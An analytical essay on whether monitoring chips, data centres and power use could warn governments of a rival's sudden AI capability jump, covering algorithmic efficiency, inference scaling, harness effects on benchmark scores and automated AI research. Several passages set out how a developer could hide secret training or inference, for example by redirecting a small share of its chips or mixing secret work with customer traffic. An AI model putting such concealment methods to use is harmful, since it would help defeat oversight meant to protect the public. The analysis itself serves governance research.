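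Benchmark results might reveal a jump after the fact. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress and found that their method could detect it within two to three months under realistic conditions. But the method also gave false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations that had no acceleration. If the hypothetical system described earlier, which catches 80 per cent of breakthroughs, had a false-alarm rate that high, only 10 per cent of its alarms would be real. The method also needs published scores, which a state would not supply if it kept its best model secret.

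### Would monitoring become infeasible?

Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. He considers an agreement that bans training runs above a compute threshold and moves all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. The agreement works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters to train and models trained below the threshold remain safe.

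As algorithms improve, governments would first have to monitor smaller clusters. Later, a developer could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. At the extreme, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough, and Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would then be infeasible. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since governments cannot make researchers forget a method. He also warns that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and recommends that governments act early.

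Algorithmic progress would eventually undermine compute monitoring, but how soon depends on how fast the compute required for a capability falls. Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. One H100 running for a year at a quarter of its peak speed would perform about 8 × 10²¹ operations, so a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would have to require about 12,700 times less compute before that chip could produce it in a year. That would take 8.6 years at 3 times a year, about four years at 10 times and 2.3 years at 60 times. At Gundlach's rate of 1.6 times a year, it would take 20 years. Monitoring would fail well before the end of any of these periods, because inspectors could not keep track of every cluster of a few hundred chips.

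These dates assume that the rate stays constant over a very large fall in compute. Mertens and colleagues found a drop of about that size, almost 8,000-fold, but for a low score that a model had already passed by January 2023. No comparable record exists for the most advanced capabilities. Progress on small clusters would also be slower if many gains appear only with large amounts of compute, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

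The figure of 60 is the rate at which developers catch up with a model that somebody has already built. Under an agreement that worked, nobody would have trained a dangerous model, so there would be nothing to distil and no proof that one was possible. The lower estimates seem more suitable for that case. If the leading developers continue without an agreement, the faster rate may well apply to everyone behind them.

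Barnett says that governments would probably also need to restrict AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. A threshold with a tenfold reserve would last seven months even if algorithmic progress cut the compute required 60-fold a year, and longer at lower rates, so he may be too pessimistic about how soon they would need to. Restrictions on research would be hard to verify, though he notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, and that rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme.

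If distributed training let developers train one model across many small clusters, each below the permitted size, a dangerous model might also escape monitoring despite using a great deal of compute overall. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or watching for suspicious data traffic between them.

Barnett's agreement would have to stop every developer, including small ones, whereas a government that wants strategic warning is mostly concerned with a few powerful rivals. A rival that owned 100,000 chips would have little reason to train on only 13. It would more likely use the better method on all 100,000 to pursue a new capability. An observer counting chips would notice no change, as with the two identical data centres in the opening example.

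## Whether algorithmic discoveries need enough compute to be noticed

Before a rival can run a better method on its chips, its researchers have to find that method and test it, and both take compute. Supporters of compute monitoring argue that this work would reveal a breakthrough before the rival could use it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Finding an improvement takes experiments.
2. Proving that the improvement works at the frontier takes large experiments.
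3. Turning it into a capability takes a large training run.
4. Each of these steps leaves a signal that an outsider can tell apart from ordinary activity.

Compute monitoring can still give warning if some of the steps are invisible, but the warning is shorter. An observer who notices only the training run has at most the length of the run plus the time the rival takes to put the model to use. Epoch AI expects the length of training runs to level off at about nine months.

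### What published discoveries cost

A year before *The Closing Window*, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tried to measure how much experimental compute (computation spent on testing ideas) a discovery takes. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two models whose developers had published a lot about their training. For each innovation, he added up the operations in all the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

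Nine of the 36 discoveries took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. The researchers still needed hardware for a short test. For ZeRO, a way to spread a model's memory over many chips, that hardware was about as fast as 50 H100s.

The table shows what some of the other experiments would take on H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed. The last column indicates scale, not a realistic running time, since a series of experiments could not actually be run in two seconds.

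| Innovation | Operations in the published experiments | Time on 8 H100s | Equivalent time for a site with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into fragments of words) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 75 minutes | under 1 second |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 hours | 2 seconds |
| FlashAttention (speeds up a central step of the Transformer) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 4 days | 25 seconds |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (balance model size against training data) | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1.7 years | 70 minutes |
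| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several steps ahead) | 3.85 × 10²³ | 6 years | 4 hours |

Multi-token prediction took more operations than anything else on the list. The Transformer was among the discoveries that took the fewest, though it brought by far the largest efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips of a type much slower than the H100.

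Among algorithmic innovations that took more than a negligible amount of computation, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, those would draw 1.2 MW, far below the roughly 10 MW at which satellites reliably find a data centre.

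Barnett also asked how many of the innovations researchers could have made under a cap on compute. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them, as would a cap on total operations set at the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

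The half of the innovations that eight chips would have allowed are probably older and needed less compute than the rest. Based on operation counts alone, eight H100s could have completed any one of 16 innovations within two months. Eleven others would each have taken more than a year, and ten of those eleven date from 2022 or later. The catalogue gives no hardware figure for nine of the eleven, so the finding about eight chips may somewhat overstate what small laboratories could have done.

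The catalogue has larger gaps, most of which Barnett points out himself. It counts only the experiments that researchers published and leaves out their failures. It often misses later tests of whether an innovation still helps in a much bigger model. It covers nothing after pre-training and no closed laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which work at the largest scale. The figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because people with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

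If failures and preliminary work used a hundred times as much compute as the published experiments, the Transformer would have taken 100 H100s about two days, and multi-token prediction would have taken the site with 100,000 H100s 18 days. The first premise is therefore true of most discoveries, but the amounts of compute are small for anyone who owns a large data centre.

### A cheap discovery in an expensive search

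Closed laboratories spend heavily on experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Supporters of monitoring could fairly cite this as evidence that discovery takes far more compute than Barnett's catalogue suggests.

But a budget of that size would also make any single discovery hard to see. At $2 an hour for each H100, which Epoch AI gives as the general industry rate, the experiments behind multi-token prediction would cost about $860,000. OpenAI spent more than 5,000 times that amount on exploratory work in 2024. A laboratory that tests thousands of ideas uses a great many chips whether or not the ideas work, so someone monitoring its total compute use could tell that it is searching but learn little about whether it has found anything.

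Laboratories tend to use the chips they can afford, so a large compute budget does not prove that the search for new algorithms needed one. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. A company with that research budget could run half as many experiments and still test many ideas.

A rival that is catching up may need even fewer experiments, because it can copy ideas and distil a leading model. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude for distillation. Denain and Wu expected companies that are catching up to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leading companies do. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

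### Gains that appear only at scale

The second premise has better support, because some methods look unimpressive until researchers try them with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and, for an early form of the Transformer, 352 times at 2023 levels.

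A researcher with few chips might therefore see a modest gain and drop a method that would have greatly improved a large model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may even make small models worse and large ones better. Conversely, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but hurts performance when compute is plentiful.

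Small experiments can mislead researchers about how to train large models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Later work traced errors in the rule partly to the small size of the models used to derive it. The Chinchilla scaling laws, based on much larger experiments, corrected the rule in 2022. The correction made little difference at small scales, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels.

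Small experiments can still show that a new algorithm is promising. The Transformer's inventors saw its promise with eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days, also on eight older chips, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with model size even among models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They already knew which design had won, but a laboratory could test a new idea the same way, by trying it at several small sizes and seeing whether the gain grows.

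But it could not get a reliable figure for the gain at the frontier this way. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in slope between the two designs by a quarter, their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 moved from 3,360 times to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. A developer about to commit a large data centre for months would want better evidence, which is why developers do what Epoch AI calls derisking runs before the final run.

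Whether the runs that test an algorithmic discovery are large enough to notice depends on who does them. The Chinchilla experiments needed more compute than almost any university had, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s could do the same number of operations in 70 minutes. It could finish a test a tenth the size of the run that produced Grok 4 in about 23 days. An outsider with a few hundred chips probably could not prove a breakthrough at the frontier without acquiring enough compute to be noticed, but a rival with a large data centre could do so without building another.

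The need for large experiments also affects how fast AI systems could improve AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that AI labour could readily replace research compute under one set of assumptions, but could hardly replace it at all if progress depends on frontier-scale experiments.

Forethought adds that growth in compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to find. If the Transformer were still undiscovered in 2026, even a poor implementation would beat an LSTM by so much at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss it. By the same reasoning, as a rival's data centres grow, its researchers would need less insight to find methods that nobody could have recognised before. An observer would see the growth without knowing which methods it had made discoverable.

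### The run that turns a method into a capability

A new model design usually requires training from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days to train on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. A method ten times as efficient would reach the same result on the same chips in 9 to 17 days. If the rival wanted the best possible model, it would probably train for the full three to five months, which would give the government longer to notice.

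Methods that improve an existing model need much less compute. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which achieved a roughly tenfold gain, were built from models the company had already trained. Epoch AI assumes that the additional training took between 1 and 30 per cent of the original model's compute. If the original model's compute was within Epoch's range for GPT-4o, the site with 100,000 H100s could do the additional training in between about an hour and a week. The reasoning models also used more compute for each answer, which monitoring might detect separately.

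A more capable model can even come from a smaller training run than its predecessor. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, while OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An observer who measured OpenAI's progress by the size of its final runs would have wrongly inferred a decline, though Epoch AI expected those runs to grow again with the next flagship model.

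The third premise therefore holds for some breakthroughs but not others. It is most plausible when the rival wants to scale up a new design as far as possible, and least plausible when the breakthrough is a new way to train an existing model.

### Who gains most from a new method

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a new method usually helps those with the most compute reach new capabilities first. More efficient training lets more people afford a given level of performance (the "access effect") and gives everyone more performance for what they already spend (the "performance effect").

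Suppose that three developers have 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 chips, and that all three learn of a method ten times as efficient. The second developer can now do what the first could do before, and the third can do what the second could. But the first can now do what would previously have taken a million chips, so it is likely to reach any new capability before the others. They reach it later, as methods improve further.

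Algorithmic gains that grow with scale increase the advantage of developers with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations may have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels.

The basic version of this model assumes that everyone learns of the method. In the case that worries a government, only the rival knows it, and a developer with less compute could then overtake the leader. How good the secret method would have to be follows from the two stocks of chips:

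**gain in efficiency needed to draw level = leader's compute / rival's compute**

The Horinger campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If both used all their chips in the same way, a developer with only that campus would need a method about 21 times as efficient as OpenAI's to match it. A 21-fold gain is about twice the gain from early reasoning models. A developer with half of OpenAI's compute would need only a twofold gain, and Gundlach and colleagues found several changes that each came close to that.

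A surprise at the frontier is thus most likely to come from a developer that already has a great deal of compute. Such a developer also has an advantage in finding new methods. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest spenders can attract the best researchers and increasingly keep their results to themselves. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

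There are exceptions. If performance on a task has a ceiling, the leader's additional compute stops helping and others catch up, as happened with recognising handwritten digits, where programs have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. A rival that only needs a model good enough for one kind of attack may not care who has the best one. Some dangerous capabilities may also come from specialised models that need little compute. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. A rival could also steal a finished model, which would take no training compute.

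### Why a data centre looks the same after a discovery

Even when a step towards a breakthrough takes a lot of compute, a government gets a warning only if it can distinguish that step from the rival's usual computing. The owner of a data centre has already paid for the chips and so has a strong incentive to keep them busy. When researchers find a promising method, they test it in place of something else, so the data centre needs about as much cooling as before.

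Final training runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so the load may change somewhat when a final run begins. But a laboratory trains models all the time, and a run with the old method would use the same chips for about the same number of weeks.

The compute used in the largest training runs is hard to measure, even afterwards and in a fairly open country. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had press reports about OpenAI's spending and satellite images of the Microsoft site in Arizona. Even so, its highest estimates for the number of chips and days together imply 4.6 times as much compute as its lowest. An analyst with an equally rough estimate of a secret run's compute would struggle to work out how good the method was, even if they could test the finished model.

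Outsiders also struggle to tell what share of a company's chips goes to frontier AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with some four million H100-equivalents in operation. It divides them between cloud customers, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind and services such as recommendations. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets slightly under half, and cannot say whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. If Google moved 100,000 H100-equivalents from recommendations to a secret project, it would be moving 2.5 per cent of its total. A state that runs its own data centres could do the same and would publish no accounts.

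Whole data centers can also change users, as Colossus 1 did. Epoch AI reports that its owner, SpaceX, now rents capacity to Google as well as Anthropic.

New construction is easier to see, but companies build with or without a breakthrough. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A rival that doubled its capacity in a year after a discovery would have grown more slowly than either.

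The fourth premise is the weakest. In the invented example, a government puts the chance of a breakthrough at 5 per cent a year. A busy data centre is about as likely in a year without a breakthrough as in a year with one, so seeing that a data centre is busy leaves the government's estimate at about 5 per cent.

### A short list of suspects without a date

A government can still use the need for compute to decide where to look. Epoch AI names five developers that probably had the most compute at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. It estimates that Anthropic had access to more than a million H100-equivalents and xAI to 600,000 to 700,000. All five are American, but a government could make a similar list for a rival state. That list should include cloud companies and other large owners, whose chips the state could requisition.

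Such a list changes slowly and cannot show when a developer on it has made a breakthrough. A developer may be listed for years before making one, or may never make one. A government that treated being listed as a warning would have to keep responding for as long as the developer stayed on the list.

The best reply in defence of monitoring is that a rival with a breakthrough would change its behaviour. If the method works better at scale, the breakthrough makes each additional chip worth more. The rival would then have good reason to move chips from other work, buy as many as it could and start building data centres, perhaps faster than one would expect from its revenue or past plans.

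A change in a rival's construction would help to reveal a breakthrough that needs much more compute than the rival has. Rushed construction would be visible for a year or more, and a government could take it seriously without knowing the method. But the rival could use the method on its existing chips in the meantime, and the first new capability might arrive well before the new buildings were finished. A patient rival could also keep to its old construction schedule to avoid attention.

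A short list of sites also makes other kinds of intelligence more productive. An intelligence service can't place sources in every laboratory and server room in a large country, but it may be able to place them at five or ten sites. If one of those sources reported that researchers had suddenly dropped their other projects, the government would know roughly when a breakthrough had happened. It could also use the number of chips at the site to check whether a breakthrough there could matter. Compute monitoring would then have helped to produce a warning, but only if the source had good access and analysts believed the report.

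## Whether a build-up of inference compute reveals a capability jump

A rival could reach a new capability by scaling inference, without a training run, and an observer watching only for training runs would miss it. But if each task needed enough chips and electricity, the rival's build-up of inference compute might reveal the capability.

### How more computation improves an answer

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer. Users first did this by asking models to work through a problem step by step. OpenAI then trained o1, announced in September 2024, to do this without being asked, and reported that the model's results improved as it spent more time reasoning. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) describes how other developers soon followed, including DeepSeek with R1.

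A developer can also run many attempts and keep the best. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem, ten independent attempts have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one solution. The developer still needs a way to identify a correct answer, so this works best for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing mathematical proofs and computer programs.

An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions with tools such as a text editor. In a team of agents, one can split a problem into parts, give them to other copies of the model and combine the results.

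Finally, engineers can improve the software around the model, often called a harness. The harness determines what information the model receives and keeps between steps, and which tools it can use. A better harness can improve results while reducing computation.

The philosopher Toby Ord has examined what these methods mean for governments. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. If each tenfold increase in inference is worth a factor of x in training, then using I times as much inference gives:

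**equivalent increase in training compute = x^(log₁₀ I)**

Using 10,000 times as much inference is equivalent to increasing training compute by anywhere from 81-fold to 10,000-fold. In Ord's example, which falls within that range, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The EU AI Act's threshold for extra duties, 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between those two figures. Ord notes that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research and engineering.

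### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's flagship model under two harnesses. The Standard harness, used for every developer's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives scores and total costs for four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

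| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The model was the same throughout, so the large difference between the columns comes from the software. The higher scores also cost less. In the cases Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) with the Provider Adapter. Among the Standard harness runs, the one with the best score was the cheapest, so an observer who judged capability by the amount of computation would have thought that run the weakest.

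TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8 per cent came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The difference between Astra's two scores does not show that it improved over time, or that it is that much better than other models.

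It is also debatable whether the Provider Adapter added a capability or the Standard harness hid one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra suggest the same effect. How far this applies outside games is unclear, since ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite goals.

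A government that tests a rival's model under one harness should treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because the rival's engineers might improve the result considerably with a software change. The data centre's load could stay the same or fall after such a change.

### What larger budgets bought in mathematics

A second comparison varies the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, chose them for their difficulty and significance. A model has to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

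A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems under these rules, for $218 and $247, in 15 and 16 hours. Four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

The cheapest solutions to the three additional problems cost $363, $405 and $617, so the benchmark's $300 budget would have cut off all of them. Chance also mattered, because Astra solved two of these problems in only one of three attempts each. Epoch AI changed the budget, the setup and the number of attempts together, so these results don't show how much the extra money contributed. Astra also failed in 172 attempts at other problems, which suggests a bigger budget is often not enough.

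The successful attempts cost less than $5,500, or about 2.5 per cent of the $220,000 total. Even the total is small for a large developer. At $2 an hour for an H100, it would buy 110,000 chip-hours, which a site with 100,000 H100s could supply in 66 minutes. The attempts would take longer than that because each has many steps that must run in sequence, but they could share the site with ordinary work.

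Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. In its September announcement, Epoch AI said that AI companies disclose little about the experiments behind their best mathematical results.

### Why wide use needs many chips

Monitoring is more likely to reveal a capability jump if the rival wants to use its new capability widely. In an example quoted by Schiestle and Imbrie, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says a developer might improve a model by the same amount either by raising its training budget from $1 billion to $10 billion or by raising the cost of each query from 1 cent to 15 cents.

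The second option saves $9 billion on training but costs 14 cents more per query, so it is cheaper overall until about 64 billion queries. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts ChatGPT's traffic at around 4 billion messages a day in September 2025. If each message were one such query, the extra cost would cancel the saving in 16 days. A government that wanted 10,000 answers would pay only $1,500 for them.

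Ord makes a similar point about the number of copies. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, a developer's chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference in autumn 2025. To handle the same number of tasks with 100 times the computation per task, it would have needed the equivalent of about 48 million, or almost 600 campuses the size of Horinger. An observer would be very unlikely to miss construction on that scale.

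Ord adds that the first AI systems to match human workers might cost more to run than the workers cost to employ. If the developer chose to demonstrate such a system, policymakers could see it before it had much effect on the economy. That would give useful warning of mass automation, or of a military plan that needed millions of agents.

However, the chips need not be in one place. Training benefits from having them close together, but a developer can spread inference over many sites. Ord therefore expects governments to find it harder to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres. Tens of millions of chips would still be conspicuous if they were spread out, but ten thousand would not.

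### Redirecting 1 per cent of a fleet, then 50 per cent

A rival may need only a few results, such as a way into a particular network or the design of one weapon. Ord suggests that the first threat from inference scaling could come from someone using perhaps 100,000 times the usual computation on a small number of important tasks.

Epoch AI estimates that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.8 to 1.4 million. About 44 per cent of these ran inference, which leaves around 620,000 for training and experiments. Epoch AI later estimated about 1.7 million for the end of 2025, but the earlier estimate is broken down by use. The table shows what OpenAI would have to give up to redirect part of this fleet to a secret project.

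| | 1 per cent | 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 11,000 | 550,000 |
| Power at 1.2 kilowatts each | 13 MW | 660 MW |
| Share of inference compute, if it all came from there | 2.3% | 115% |
| Share of research compute, if it all came from there | 1.8% | 89% |
| Time to supply 110,000 chip-hours | 10 hours | 12 minutes |

An outsider would almost certainly miss the 1 per cent, since the buildings would look no different. If OpenAI took the chips from those serving customers, it would lose 2.3 per cent of its inference capacity. ChatGPT's daily messages had grown 5.8-fold in a year, and at that pace demand grows by 2.3 per cent in about five days, so the loss would look like a slight delay in adding servers.

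An analyst could not find the redirected chips by subtraction either, because the 90 per cent interval for the size of the fleet is 600,000 H100-equivalents wide, more than 50 times the number redirected. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so analysts often have to infer the number from power capacity and spending. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their compute from cloud companies, which complicates the count.

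Yet in a day 1 per cent could supply more than twice the chip-hours that $220,000 buys. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI's inference compute could run about 7 million "digital workers", each doing as much as one person on the tasks that AI can already do. The redirected chips could run about 160,000 of them, or 1,600 if each needed 100 times as much computation. These worker counts are very rough, since Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the 7 million runs from 400,000 to around 300 million.

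Whether anyone would notice OpenAI diverting 50 per cent of its fleet depends on where the chips came from. They could not all come from inference, which used less than half the fleet. If half of the diverted chips came from inference and half from research, OpenAI would lose about 57 per cent of its inference capacity. Customers would soon complain of slow answers, strict limits or worse models, and the press would report it. That would be a fairly strong signal, though a surge in demand or a technical fault can cause the same complaints.

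If OpenAI took all of these chips from research, its service could continue unchanged. It would have to stop most experiments and training, but outsiders might see nothing until the next model was late. A state laboratory without customers would have no public service whose slowdown could reveal the change. So an outsider might miss even the redirection of half a fleet, although a source inside the company would know at once.

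The same applies to automated AI research, which runs partly as inference. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of very rapid progress, projects that a leading company will be running about a million superintelligent AIs on 6 per cent of its compute by the end of 2027.

### Telling training from inference at the meter

An observer with access to the site could learn more. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) finds that training and inference need comparable amounts of power but use it differently. Training is a large load that stays fairly steady from hour to hour, though it can drop to 20 to 25 per cent of full power within seconds before recovering. The inference load varies more randomly.

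Researchers have begun to turn such differences into tests. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson and colleagues look for this rhythm in readings from a meter on the facility's power supply. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute windows. At that rate, a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day, so an inspector would need to combine many windows. Over a full day, the method detected at least 87 per cent of runs even when the operator used the most effective disguise the researchers tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Nobody has yet shown that it works as well in a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar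 rhythm could trigger it.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, from which they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. An inspector using this method would need physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site.

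These methods would help enforce a ban on secret training, but they do much less to reveal a capability jump that comes from inference. If a rival declares that a data centre serves customers and the meter shows that it is running inference, the site passes inspection. The classes that Gargiulo and Kulp tested do not distinguish a million conversations from a long search for one weapon design.

Inspectors might notice if a supposed chatbot service used as much power at night as at midday. A rival could hide the secret work by mixing it with real customer traffic. Records of how much computation each request used would be more informative, but they are in the operator's software, so the operator could withhold or falsify them.

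### How quickly the footprint shrinks

Even a capability that is conspicuously expensive at first does not stay expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only threefold, because each token from the newer model cost more.

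The fall has been faster over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 report which found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so the number of chips needed probably falls more slowly. *The Price of Progress* attributes a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

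Suppose that a capability at first requires half of the chips in a fleet the size of OpenAI's. If the number of chips needed falls threefold a year, it will reach 1 per cent of the same fleet after 3.6 years. If it falls 13-fold a year, it will reach that level after 18 months.

A rival therefore has to choose between using the capability early, which may disrupt its other work, and waiting until it can easily hide that use. Monitoring has some value here because a rival in a hurry takes a greater risk of exposure. But the rival faces this choice only if the first version is that expensive. Astra's five solutions cost between $47 and $1,384 per successful attempt, so a rival could have hidden that kind of work from the start.

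### Using inference to train the next model

Developers can also use inference to produce better training data. They give a model a lot of computation for each task and then train a new model to reach the same results with less. If they repeat this, each model starts from a higher level than the last.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It used a model to guide a search through possible moves, trained the model on the results and repeated the process over 29 million games. After 40 days it had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without the search, the trained model still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

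It is uncertain whether the same process would take language models as far. A program can always check who won a game of Go, but many useful tasks have no such check. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used o1 to generate training data for its successor, o3, but in October 2025 he knew of no laboratory that had repeated AlphaGo Zero's success with a language model.

If the method worked, the laboratory would use inference heavily inside its own walls, where it might look like ordinary service to customers. The finished model could then need little compute to run, so even wide use would require no unusual build-up of chips. Ord warns that governments might not know whether progress was accelerating or whether they needed emergency measures. The EU AI Act counts the compute used for this internal inference towards its threshold, but he notes that the Act requires oversight only once a company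 places the model on the EU market. He recommends that governments require companies to disclose what their best internal models can do and how they plan to improve them. A government can impose that rule on its own companies, but it would need a rival government's consent to apply it to the rival's companies.

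## How fast automated AI research could move

Training a model on its predecessor's best answers is one of many ways AI systems can help improve AI. If they also chose the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the code, each generation could help build a better one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It might lead to a software-driven intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress without additional hardware.

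If the feedback depended on better chips, outsiders could follow it, because factories and data centres take years to build. If it needed only better software, a developer could put each new model to work almost at once in its existing data centres.

### A research workforce that grows by itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge a developer's research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. The paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

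The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute can produce about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. That gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the figure for tokens per working day is off by a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more compute to run than today's models.

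Several factors slow the loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Research also needs compute for experiments and data for training. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a long training run takes months regardless of how many researchers there are.

### The model in symbols

Economists have a standard model of innovation that covers the first two of these frictions. Let A stand for the quality of a developer's algorithms and L for its research labour. Then:

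**growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)**

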